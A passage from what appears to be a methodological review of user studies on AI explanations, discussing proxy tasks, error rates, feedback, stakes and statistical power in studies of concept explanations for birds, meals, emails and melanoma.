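Kim and colleagues describe their set-up as "still far from real-world uses" of explanations. For example, participants didn't see the species names, but a birdwatcher would, and might know at once that the species doesn't live nearby.

### The same meals with two different tasks

Buçinca and colleagues directly tested whether a proxy task gives the same results as a decision task. They ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and almost the same explanations. For each meal, a simulated AI predicted whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. It was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

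In the proxy experiment, 183 people on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph of each meal, its true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answer, and 65 saw its answer with an explanation.

Everyone who saw explanations got two kinds, one in each half of the session. One kind showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call these explanations "inductive" because people have to work out the pattern from examples. The other kind, which they call "deductive", listed the main ingredients that the AI had identified. This list works much like a concept explanation because it names things that people can check against the photograph. In one case, the AI had misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon.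 Unlike the concepts in a CBM, the ingredients came from a simulated AI and people couldn't edit them.

| | Guessing the AI's answer | Deciding for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI with example photographs | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the AI with ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Average trust with examples (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Average trust with ingredient lists (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
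| Accuracy with examples when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredient lists when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answers preferred the example photographs, while people who made decisions preferred the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the guessing task would therefore have chosen the explanation that most users of the real system liked less.

That choice would have been lucky. When the AI gave wrong advice, people deciding for themselves were right 63% of the time with the examples and 48% of the time with the ingredient lists (p = 0.01), and the proxy task did not indicate this difference in accuracy.

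The results of the two experiments conflicted less on overall accuracy. People guessed the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and people making decisions also did about equally well with both. The difference appeared only on the meals the AI got wrong, and each person saw about three of those with each kind of explanation. A gap of 15 percentage points is therefore roughly half a meal per person, which is little evidence about each participant.

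Explanations in general seemed to help with decisions. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 46% for those with no help. The reported p-value of 0.02 for the six-point difference is probably too low, because the test appears to treat the roughly 2,000 answers as independent when they came from only 84 people. The comparison between examples and ingredient lists doesn't have this problem, because it is based on differences within each of the 65 people who saw both.

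### Forced attention

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, since they can't predict the AI's decision without looking at what it recognised. Someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and go along with the AI, and people often avoid mental effort when they can.

On this account, people who had to study the explanations preferred the examples because they were easier to use. People making decisions could ignore the more demanding ingredient lists and accept the AI's advice, which would explain why they missed more of its mistakes when it gave lists. The lists may also have made them trust the AI more because it seemed to know more than they did.

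The explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how long people looked at anything. In the proxy experiment, people rated the ingredient lists as only slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). The two experiments also differed in other ways. People guessing the AI's answer knew the true fat content, while people making decisions saw the AI's recommendation instead. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the experiments, and they paid $2 for guessing and $5 for deciding.

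A third study provides some support for the idea. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example photographs and ten found them easier to understand, so their views were closer to those of the people who had guessed the AI's answers online. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants pay attention to them, as the proxy task had done.

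Eight out of 11 would be surprising if the students had the same preferences as the online decision-makers. But the students were also younger, were mostly in graduate school, and had a researcher present, any of which could have affected what they liked. Many said the examples made it easier to spot mistakes, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong advice more often when they saw examples, which is the opposite of what happened online.

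If thinking aloud changes how people use explanations, it creates a problem for studies of experts. Researchers who can recruit only a few doctors often ask them to talk through their decisions, to learn as much as possible from each one. Those doctors may examine the concepts much more carefully than they would during a busy clinic.

### How far the nutrition result carries

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and reported the same main results, which makes a fluke less likely. No other team seems to have published a replication. One good example is enough to show that proxy tasks can mislead, but not that they usually do, or that example photographs are generally safer than lists of concepts.

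Other studies give reasons to doubt that last conclusion. In the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, the similar photographs could lead experts to abandon correct answers, but the written descriptions did not. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how well the answer-only group did on the AI's mistakes, so the 48% with ingredient lists might have been better than the result with no explanation.

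The participants' knowledge may matter a great deal. People with no help judged only 46% of the meals correctly, no better than chance. To use an ingredient list, participants had to know roughly how fatty each food was and then combine the amounts. One student said the lists made her think harder and rely on her own experience with food. A dermatologist already knows what a plaque suggests, so she might find a list of concepts easier to use than four photographs of other patients.

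The tendency to skip explanations could well carry over to clinics. Buçinca and colleagues cite research showing that people often avoid effortful reasoning even in medical diagnosis, and a doctor with a full waiting room has more reason to save time than a study participant. But she also has more reason to be careful, since a wrong diagnosis could harm her patient.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites the nutrition experiments and calls for proxy tasks with a proven connection to real ones. It also recommends that participants have some background knowledge, but not so much that it affects their judgement. This makes the experiment cleaner but excludes most of the doctors a medical system is intended for.

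To test whether a proxy task predicts which explanations help with real decisions, researchers could randomly assign people either to predict a model's answers or to make the decisions themselves, using the same cases and explanations. They would need to compare more than two kinds of explanation, because a useless proxy task would still pick the better of two by chance about half the time. If the same concept explanations performed best in both tasks, first with lay people and then with dermatologists, researchers would have good reason to use the cheaper prediction task to choose between new versions.

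## Session length, stakes, feedback and error rates

Even when participants make a decision themselves instead of predicting the model's answer, they usually finish within 15 minutes. The table lists the task, duration and pay per participant for some of the studies.

| Study | What each person did | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Judged a classifier's answers with one explanation method | Average of 6.6 minutes (BagNet), 6.9 (Grad-CAM), 10.4 (ProtoTree) or 13.6 (ProtoPNet) | $12 an hour |
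| Buçinca and colleagues, guessing the AI's answer | 24 meals | Average of 7 minutes | $2 |
| Buçinca and colleagues, deciding for oneself | 24 meals | Average of 10 minutes | $5 |
| The tests of concept crops with huskies, leaves and foxes | Studied 15 images and predicted the model's answers for 21 more | 5 to 8 minutes | $1.40 |
| Bogani and colleagues | 10 emails or 10 sparrows | Not reported | £1.30, plus £5 for the five most accurate in each group |

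Participants spent at most 25 seconds on each meal decision, which for most of them included reading the AI's advice and rating how well they understood it. This pace may be realistic, since someone clearing an inbox may spend less time on an email. The bigger difference from real use is that people return to tasks like email every day.

### What changes with longer use

A regular user has time to learn which of a model's concept detectors are reliable. Bogani and colleagues tested the sparrow model's detectors on 59 photographs of the two species. The "striped chest" detector marked 97% of the birds that the dataset labels as striped, but only 54% of the birds it marked had that label. These figures imply that it marked about 54 of the 59 birds, so its blue box was almost useless for telling the species apart. The "white throat" box was more informative, because 82% of the birds it marked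 had the label. Somebody who used the system every day might learn to ignore the stripes box and look at the throat. A participant who sees ten birds has little chance to work this out, so the benefit of the concepts could grow with practice.

People might also stop using the explanations. In both studies by Furby and colleagues, participants changed concepts less often as the session went on. Among the Blackjack players, this decline occurred only for concepts that the model had got right. When the model got a concept wrong, players kept making about two changes per hand. Furby and colleagues conclude that people explore the model at first and later intervene only where they need to. The steady rate for wrong concepts supports this, since boredom would probably have reduced both kinds of change.

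The evidence from the doctors is much weaker. Interventions fell sharply in the group with saliency maps, and easier images at the end can't explain the decline because the doctors saw the images in random order. But that group made only 11 changes in total, on five images. In the group without the maps, interventions fell and then recovered.

Even the Blackjack result covers only 14 games in one sitting. Just 29 of the players' 243 changes altered the model's suggested move. Someone who keeps correcting a model without changing its answer has good reason to stop after a week or two, even if the corrections are right.

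Longer use could also affect what people can do without the system. A beginner might learn which features birders look for from labels such as "white throat" and eventually identify birds alone, or she might get used to reading the boxes and look less carefully at the birds. The game study by Das, Chernova and Kim came closest to measuring this by comparing solo play before and after explanations. But it had only 15 people in each condition and tested them soon after the help ended, so it can't show what would happen after months of use.

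To find out, researchers would have to take the AI away after some weeks of use and compare its users with similar people who had never had it. None of the studies in the table brought participants back on another day. A longer session is only a partial substitute. Müller's railway study lasted up to two and a half hours, which gave people plenty of practice but no time to forget what they had learned or fall into a routine.

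### Imagined risk and real consequences

Kim and colleagues studied stakes by asking participants to imagine using AI at three levels of risk. The low-risk example was identifying birds for science or education, the medium-risk one was recognising groceries at an automatic checkout, and the high-risk one was interpreting the scene around a self-driving car. At the end of each study, participants entered the lowest accuracy at which they would switch from the model they had just used to one that gave no explanations.

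On average, people wanted the unexplained model to be more accurate than the explained one by 6.2 percentage points in the low-risk setting, 8.2 in the medium-risk setting and 10.9 in the high-risk setting. If the explained model were right 80% of the time, the average participant in the high-risk setting would choose it over an unexplained model that was right up to about 91% of the time, accepting more than twice as many mistakes in return for explanations.

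This is a surprisingly large amount of accuracy to give up for explanations, given that people in the same set of experiments accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers about birds when shown explanations. They seem to have valued explanations as a way to catch mistakes more than their own results justified. Kim and colleagues point out that the opposite preference would also be reasonable, since a person may want the most accurate model when lives are at risk.

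The answers are weak evidence about behaviour in a job with real consequences. Participants lost nothing by entering a higher number, and they may have thought their numbers should rise because the risk rose across the three scenarios. The question was also about which model to adopt, which a hospital decides once, whereas its doctors decide many times a day whether to read an explanation.

Concern about liability might lead one of those doctors to study the concepts carefully and record them in her notes, so that she can justify her diagnosis later. Another might follow the AI because overruling it and being wrong would be harder to defend. Time pressure matters too, because some explanations take much longer to use than others. The ProtoPNet sessions lasted about twice as long as the heatmap sessions, partly because participants also had to rate how similar the matched parts looked. Someone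 who says in an unhurried study that explanations are worth 11 points of accuracy may not open them when patients are waiting.

Researchers can create small but real stakes by paying for accuracy, but a bonus brings its own incentives. In the sparrow study, five people in a group of about 85 won £5, an average of about 30p per participant. Anyone who copied the AI every time would have got eight out of ten birds right, which was probably too few to win when the groups with concepts averaged over 80%. The prize therefore favoured people who tried to catch the AI's mistakes.

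It also treated both kinds of mistake alike, whereas a dermatologist would fear a missed melanoma more than a false alarm. A study could imitate this by deducting more money for one kind of mistake, which would at least show whether people then use the concepts differently.

### Finding out whether an answer was right

Bogani and colleagues give two reasons for not telling participants whether their answers were right. In many realistic settings, people can't check a decision immediately, and withholding the answers limits how much participants learn from one item to the next. If participants improved quickly during the session, their average over ten birds would mix answers they gave as beginners with answers they gave after some training.

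The claim about realism holds best when people never learn the outcomes of their decisions. For example, someone who deletes a genuine email as suspected fraud may never learn that it was genuine, and a doctor who refers a patient to another hospital may not hear the final diagnosis.

In other cases, feedback arrives late or only for some decisions. If a dermatologist suspects melanoma and removes a patch of skin, she will learn from the laboratory report whether she was right. If she decides the patch is harmless and sends the patient home, she may learn of a mistake only when the patient returns months later, or not at all. Over the years she will get a good idea of how often she and the AI raise false alarms, but a much poorer idea of how many cancers they miss. A study with no feedback resembles early use of such a system more than long-term use.

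Feedback can also correct people's opinion of their own understanding. Kim and colleagues asked participants three times how well they understood the explanation method. The average rating was 3.7 after the instructions, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good", and 3.8 after the task. It fell to 3.5 after participants saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. The drop is small, but studies that ask about understanding before revealing scores will tend to get inflated ratings.

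Without feedback, a visibly wrong concept may be people's best sign that the model is unreliable. In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues counted the concepts the model got wrong for each bird it had classified correctly. With fixed concepts, each additional wrong concept reduced the odds that people would answer correctly by an estimated 28%. With editable concepts, the odds didn't fall. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the decline in the fixed group was not significant on its own, and no bird had more than two wrong concepts.

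If the pattern is real, people who can't correct a wrong box may reject a good answer because of it. The effect might be weaker in a clinic where lab results regularly show that the model's diagnoses are right even when some of its concepts are wrong, or stronger if doctors see the same concept fail week after week. A study could test this by randomly assigning participants to get feedback on every case, on no cases, or only on the cases they call dangerous.

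### How often the AI is wrong

Researchers usually decide how many of the AI's mistakes participants will see. The error rate was 20% in the sparrow and email studies, 25% in the meal experiments and 50% in the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues. These high rates are practical, because a study can't show whether explanations help people catch mistakes if the AI makes very few, but they also affect the main result.

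The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, a the share that people get right when the AI is right, and w the share that people get right when the AI is wrong. Then:

overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × w

In the sparrow study, people with editable concepts were right 89% of the time when the AI was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, their overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 60% = 83.2%, in line with the reported 83%.

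For the group without support, Bogani and colleagues report 73% overall and 74% on the birds the AI classified correctly. This implies about 69% on the birds the AI misclassified, since (73 − 0.8 × 74) ÷ 0.2 = 69. The same method gives 55% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 50% for people who saw fixed concepts. Because the published figures are rounded, each estimate could be off by 4 or 5 points. The table applies the formula to three levels of AI accuracy.

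| AI accuracy | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| 80% (as in the study) | 73.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| 98% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 88.4% |

Unaided accuracy changes slightly because the calculation varies the mix of birds, and people without support found the birds the AI misclassified a little harder. It wouldn't change if researchers improved the model and kept the same birds.

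With the 80% accurate AI, editable concepts appear to add about 10 points over no support. With the 50% accurate AI, they add only 3, and people do slightly worse with the other two kinds of support than alone, though that could be due to rounding. With the 98% accurate AI, editable concepts add over 14 points, but everyone would do better by copying the AI. For every 100 birds, people with editable concepts would fix about one of the AI's two mistakes and reject about 11 of its right answers.

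So the same behaviour could suggest that concepts help people outperform the AI, or that they lead people to make its results worse, depending on the error rate. The estimates for cases where the AI was wrong are also uncertain, because each participant saw only two.

When the AI in the email study was wrong, people with fixed concepts were 13 points more accurate than people who saw only its answer. At the study's error rate of 20%, this advantage adds 2.6 points to overall accuracy. In normal testing the model was wrong about 7.7% of emails, so the advantage would add only 1 point. It might still matter if those few emails were dangerous.

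### When mistakes are rare

All these calculations assume that a and w stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes. They probably wouldn't, because people who learned that an AI was right 98% of the time would presumably accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

Suppose people with editable concepts, working with the 98% accurate AI, came to answer correctly 97% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy would be 95.7%, about 7 points higher than in the table, even though they would catch half as many of the AI's mistakes. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether people are still checking the AI's answers. In a clinic, the few mistakes a doctor no longer catches could matter more than the improvement in the average.

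Psychologists have found a similar problem in visual search, called the prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in x-rays of bags, when targets are rare. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner and need stronger evidence to decide that a target is there. Looking for an AI's mistakes isn't quite the same task, but a doctor who has checked the concepts for 200 patients and found nothing important may well only glance at the next set.

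Participants in short studies have much less chance to become complacent. In the guessing experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI's mistakes always came at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so everyone met the first one by the fourth question. Fixing the positions made the experience comparable across participants, but a person using a 98% accurate model would typically see dozens of correct answers before the first mistake. The instructions in the sparrow study also warned everyone with AI support that the AI could make mistakes and that trusting it blindly could lower their accuracy. A hospital might give the same warning during training, but its staff wouldn't all have read it just before using the AI.

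The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In the think-aloud study by Buçinca and colleagues, students showed less distrust after a mistake they thought was reasonable for an AI. Inconsistent mistakes damaged their trust much more. One student couldn't see why the AI had failed to recognise a dessert when it had recognised others. A very accurate model may make mainly strange mistakes like this, so people's reactions to a weaker model's ordinary mistakes might not predict how they would react to it.

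Researchers also choose how common the dangerous cases are. In the study by Furby and colleagues, half of the images the doctors saw showed melanoma. The doctors recognised 88.3% of the melanomas and mistook 31.7% of the harmless growths for melanoma, so about 74% of their melanoma diagnoses were right. If only 5% of the growths had been melanomas, as could be the case in a clinic, only about 13% of those diagnoses would have been right at the same rates.

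Real dermatologists would almost certainly behave differently in that clinic, because they would know that most patches are harmless and would want stronger evidence before diagnosing cancer. This would spare many patients a needless procedure, but the doctors might also miss more melanomas. A study in which half the patients had cancer can't show whether a concept such as "plaque" would help doctors avoid those extra misses.

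Studies could use realistic error rates instead, but mistakes would then be too rare to study in a short session. If the AI were 98% accurate and each participant saw ten birds, about 82% of participants would see no mistakes. The 86 participants who could edit concepts gave about 172 answers on birds that the AI had misclassified. At a 2% error rate, they would have given about 17.

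## Sample sizes and what they can detect

Whether 172 or even 17 answers are enough depends on how large an effect the researchers are looking for. Concepts might help people name sparrows, but a study could miss the benefit if the group that saw concepts by chance included more careless people. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

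Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so that four out of five such studies would find the effect. Finding it means getting a statistically significant result, which is a difference so large that chance alone would produce one at least that big less than 5% of the time. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, gives this formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups:

n per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × s² / d² ≈ 15.7 × s² / d²

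Here d is the difference the researchers want to detect, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how far participants' scores typically fall from their group's average. The 1.960 comes from the 5% threshold, for a test that counts differences in either direction. The 0.842 comes from the 80% power. Because the formula squares d, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants.

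### Twenty-five people per group

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk to test whether concepts help people predict which scene, such as a bedroom or a corn field, a model would recognise in a photograph. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph, such as "wall" or "sky". The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible scenes, and participants guessed which scene the model had chosen.

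One group of 25 people had 8 concepts to check, another group of 25 had 16, and a group of 50 had 32. Another 25 people saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts. Everyone judged ten photographs except the people with 32 concepts, who judged five because ten had proved overwhelming.

Prediction accuracy was 64.8 ± 23.9% with 8 concepts and 60.0 ± 30.2% with example photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that concepts offer "little to no advantage" over examples.

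The paper describes the figures after the ± as standard deviations, and they can't be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. If they were, the standard deviation among 25 people would be at least 120 points, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 100.

The two groups have different spreads, so the calculation uses the average of their squares, (23.9² + 30.2²) / 2 ≈ 742, which makes s about 27 points. With 25 people per group, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was √(15.7 × 742 / 25), or about 22 points, which would mean concepts raising accuracy from 60% to 82%. If the true difference were the 4.8 points observed, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in ten, and detecting it reliably would take 15.7 × 742 / 4.8², or about 500 people per group.

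The study found no clear advantage for concepts over examples, but it didn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +20 points, so concepts could be noticeably worse than examples or much better. Researchers would need a narrower interval to show that any advantage is small. About 230 people per group would narrow it to 5 points either side of the estimate.

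Small studies can also exaggerate effects. In this study, a difference had to reach about 15 points to be significant. If the true difference were 4.8 points, any significant result in favour of concepts would have been at least three times the true size. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises treating published effects as upper bounds when planning a study.

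The comparison has another problem that more participants wouldn't solve. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated predictions from the concepts people ticked, but for the other group they used people's own guesses. They also chose photographs for which ticking the right concepts guaranteed the right prediction. The 64.8% therefore mostly measures how well people spotted concepts.

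### The limit of 32 concepts

Participants also saw a chart showing that explanations with more concepts matched the model's predictions more often, and then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation. Given five options, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The remaining 12% presumably chose 4.

The sample is large enough to support this result. With 125 people, the share of similar workers who would choose 64 concepts is probably between 3% and 12%. But Ramaswamy and colleagues also call 32 concepts an upper bound, beyond which explanations are "much less practically useful". They didn't test this, because nobody did the task with more than 32.

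Prediction accuracy barely changed with up to 32 concepts (64.8%, 63.2% and 63.6%), though the study could easily have missed a ten-point drop. The clearest drawback of more concepts was that people took longer. The median time per photograph rose from 17 seconds with 8 concepts to 46 seconds with 32. People also ticked 57% of the concepts that were present, down from 72%.

The preference has influenced later studies. Bogani and colleagues cite it as a reason for using only six concepts, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrollable list so people wouldn't see them all at once. The preference may not hold for experts. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults in a model might accept a longer list. A dermatologist who already thinks in terms of plaques and ulcers might too.

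### Planned samples and available ones

Bogani and colleagues calculated their sample size before collecting data. They simulated many data sets containing the effect they hoped to find, ran the planned analysis on each and counted how often the result was significant. They found that 340 people, or 85 per group, would give 82% power.

That figure applies to a small three-way interaction. The researchers tested whether the benefit of each kind of support depended on both the item's class and whether the model had classified it correctly. The figure doesn't give the power of the simpler comparison between people who saw concepts and people who saw only the AI's answer.

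The table shows estimates of what that comparison could detect in the bird study and what three comparisons could detect in other studies. The bird estimate comes from the published odds ratios. The others come from the formula, which is slightly optimistic for groups this small. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* recommends a more exact method for groups of fewer than about 30 people.

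| Comparison | People per group | Standard deviation | Reliably detectable difference | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues: 8 concepts or example photographs | 25 | 27 points | 22 points | 4.8 points |
| Furby and colleagues, doctors: with or without saliency maps | 6 | 8 points | 13 points | 6.7 points |
| Furby and colleagues, Blackjack with the better model: with or without concepts | 13 | 9 points | 10 points | 6.4 points |
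| Bogani and colleagues, birds: fixed concepts or label only | 85 or 86 | Not reported | About 8 points | About 3 points |

None of the studies could reliably detect a difference as small as the one it found. Even the bird study could reliably detect a benefit only if concepts raised accuracy from 79% to about 87%. The increase actually had to be slightly larger, because Bogani and colleagues made six comparisons between groups and set a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms. Their finding that concepts didn't significantly beat the label alone therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

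The expert study by Furby and colleagues is even less conclusive. The six doctors with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time and the six without them 75.0%. A one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement, gave p = 0.09, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.18. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points worse with the maps to 17 points better.

The seven doctors who changed at least one concept were only 0.6 points more accurate than the five who never did (p = 0.46). The interval for this difference runs from about 11 points worse to 12 points better, so the p-value is not evidence that interventions make no difference. Furby and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to show statistical significance.

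However, the doctors' scores varied much less than the Mechanical Turk workers', perhaps partly because the doctors all judged the same ten images. If a standard deviation of 8 points is typical, about 23 doctors per group would be enough to detect a difference of 6.7 points. That is far fewer than 500, but still a lot of dermatologists to recruit. The standard deviation is only a rough estimate because it comes from a dozen doctors, so researchers planning such a study should allow for a larger one.

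Other researchers choose an effect size by convention. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a "medium" effect, calculated that its six groups needed 318 people in total, and recruited 320 on Prolific. For two groups, a medium effect usually means a difference of half a standard deviation, which takes 63 people per group to detect. But Naqvi and colleagues report that when education researchers compare two active teaching methods, the difference is often only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 393 people per group.

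Concepts and label-only support both give participants help, so the difference between them seems more likely to be small than medium. The 4.8-point difference in the scene study is about 0.18 standard deviations. Naqvi and colleagues recommend starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For a clinic, that might be the number of extra correct diagnoses needed to justify the time doctors spend reading concepts.

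Samples in neighbouring fields are often even smaller. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Studies with two or three experts, like some that Suh and colleagues counted, can show that a label is confusing, but they can't measure a change in accuracy of a few percentage points.

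### Many answers from the same people

A study can look larger than it is if the researchers count answers instead of people. In the scene study, each group had 25 people who judged ten photographs each, giving 250 answers. But someone who misunderstands the instructions may get most of the ten wrong for the same reason, so those answers aren't ten separate pieces of evidence.

Naqvi and colleagues give a formula for this problem, called the design effect. They apply it to students in the same classroom, but it works equally well for answers from the same person:

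design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per person. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would provide the same information.

For the people who saw example photographs, the published spread implies an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.31. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.31 ≈ 3.8, so their 250 answers carry about as much information as 66 independent ones. The answers from the people with 8 concepts are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. Treating all 250 as independent would make the results look much more certain than they are.

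When Furby and colleagues compared the doctors' accuracy, they first averaged each doctor's answers into a single score, which avoided treating answers from the same doctor as independent. But their margins of error for how often doctors agreed with the model match a calculation that treats all 120 judgements as independent, so those margins are probably too narrow.

Averaging discards information about which images were hard. A mixed-effects model keeps every answer and accounts for the fact that some come from the same person or concern the same image. For answers that are right or wrong, it can take this form:

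log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of the support + person's adjustment + image's adjustment

The person's adjustment is positive for people who are generally good at the task, and the image's adjustment is positive for easy images. The model estimates how much these adjustments vary and accounts for that variation when calculating the uncertainty of the support's effect. Bogani and colleagues used models of this kind to analyze accuracy.

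Their models allowed some birds to be easier than others, but assumed that concepts help equally with every bird (on the log-odds scale). *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* includes an example that also lets an effect vary from item to item. If "striped chest" helps a lot with some photographs and not at all with others, the published margins of error would be too narrow for a claim about new photographs.

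### Photographs, concepts and models are samples too

Brunswik's complaint about small samples of faces also applies to sample size calculations that count only people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reports the same problem in brain imaging. If a region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", the usual analysis supports a conclusion only about those six words, although researchers want to draw one about nouns and verbs in general.

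Westfall and colleagues simulated studies in which responses varied moderately from word to word, and compared the usual analysis with one that allowed for this variation. Allowing for it reduced the standardised effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items. Adding people without adding items made the usual analysis more misleading, because it made the evidence appear stronger when the conclusion still depended on a few items.

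A rough formula shows what this means for a study of concepts. Suppose two groups judge birds from the same pool of k photographs, and the benefit of concepts varies between photographs with a standard deviation of t. Then:

(standard error of the average benefit)² = 2 × s² / n + t² / k

Recruiting more people reduces only the first term. The table shows the smallest benefit that a study could reliably detect for birds in general, assuming invented values of 20 points for s and 10 for t.

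| People per group | 20 photographs | 80 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10.6 points | 9.1 points |
| 850 | 6.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

With 20 photographs, researchers could not reliably detect a benefit of 5 points, however many participants they recruited. With 80 photographs, fewer than 850 people per group would be enough. Each person would still need to judge only ten birds, as long as different people saw different selections from the pool.

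Finding the photographs may be difficult, though. Bogani and colleagues had only 59 test photographs of their two species, and the model misclassified 11 of them. Their final pool of clear photographs had 16 that the model classified correctly and four that it misclassified.

Everything the bird study shows about how people handle the AI's mistakes comes from four photographs, two of each species. The finding that concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes on emails rests on at most six emails. Among the emails the model got wrong, the analysis also compared how hard the fraudulent and legitimate ones were for people. Despite hundreds of participants, the odds ratio for people without support had a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.29, so either kind could have been much harder.

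Some researchers count items when they calculate statistical power. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores for explanations with people's ratings, and treated the 25 or 30 explanations in each dataset as the sample. Samples of that size were large enough to detect only strong correlations, of 0.5 or more. The paper argues that a score with a weaker correlation would be of little practical use, which is a reasonable basis for choosing the smallest correlation a study should be able to detect.

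The concepts in a study are also a sample. Because Bogani and colleagues left out the more subjective ones, their bird result applies best to concepts that are easy to see. Which concepts appear in an explanation can also depend on the images researchers use to generate it. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene model with two sets of labelled images, the main concepts for an ice hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with one set, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. User studies of these two explanations could have very different results.

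Most studies also test a single trained model for each task. If researchers retrained the sparrow model on different photographs, it might be just as accurate but detect throats better and chests worse. Participants' accuracy could change as a result, and a study of one model can't show by how much. Researchers could train several versions and randomly assign each participant to one. This would require more computing, but no extra participants if they only wanted the average effect.

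Repeating a study with new people but the same photographs would leave the same uncertainty about whether the result holds for other photographs. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that researchers also draw new stimuli, and often more of them.

### Many lay people or a few experts

Researchers can often recruit hundreds of crowdworkers for what a dozen dermatologists would cost. The larger study will be more precise, but its estimate may be far from the effect on dermatologists. It is more useful than the smaller study when the effect differs little between the two groups compared with the uncertainty in the smaller study.

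In the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, non-experts gained about 30 points more than experts from AI support with written explanations. A study of a thousand non-experts would therefore give a precise estimate that was about 30 points too high for experts. A study of a dozen experts would come closer to the experts' true gain, even with a margin of error of 10 points.

Small expert studies are less useful when researchers compare concept explanations with the AI's answer alone. The difference could plausibly be only a few points, and a dozen experts might not be enough to show even whether concepts help or harm. A large lay study could at least show whether the concepts help anybody, but their effect on experts would still be uncertain.

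Researchers can get more information from each expert by having everyone work under both conditions. Each person is then compared with themselves, which removes much of the variation between people. If people's scores under the two conditions correlate at 0.5, a study needs about a quarter as many people in total. For the 4.8-point difference in the scene study, that would mean about 250 people instead of 1,000. The study with 12 doctors could have reliably detected a difference of about 7 points if each doctor had judged ten images with saliency maps and another ten without.

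These designs assume that the first condition doesn't affect the second, but someone who learns from the boxes to look at a sparrow's throat can keep doing so after the boxes disappear. Varying the order doesn't fully solve this, because people who start without concepts have nothing similar to carry over. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, also calculates that even a simple within-person comparison still needs more than 50 people to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

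Giving each person more images makes their score more reliable, but it can't remove differences in ability between people. If everyone in the scene study had judged 20 photographs instead of ten, the number of people needed to detect a 4.8-point difference would fall from about 505 to 445 per group. Even with unlimited photographs, it would be about 385. These estimates assume that people don't get tired or improve with practice, but the people with 32 concepts had already found ten photographs too many.

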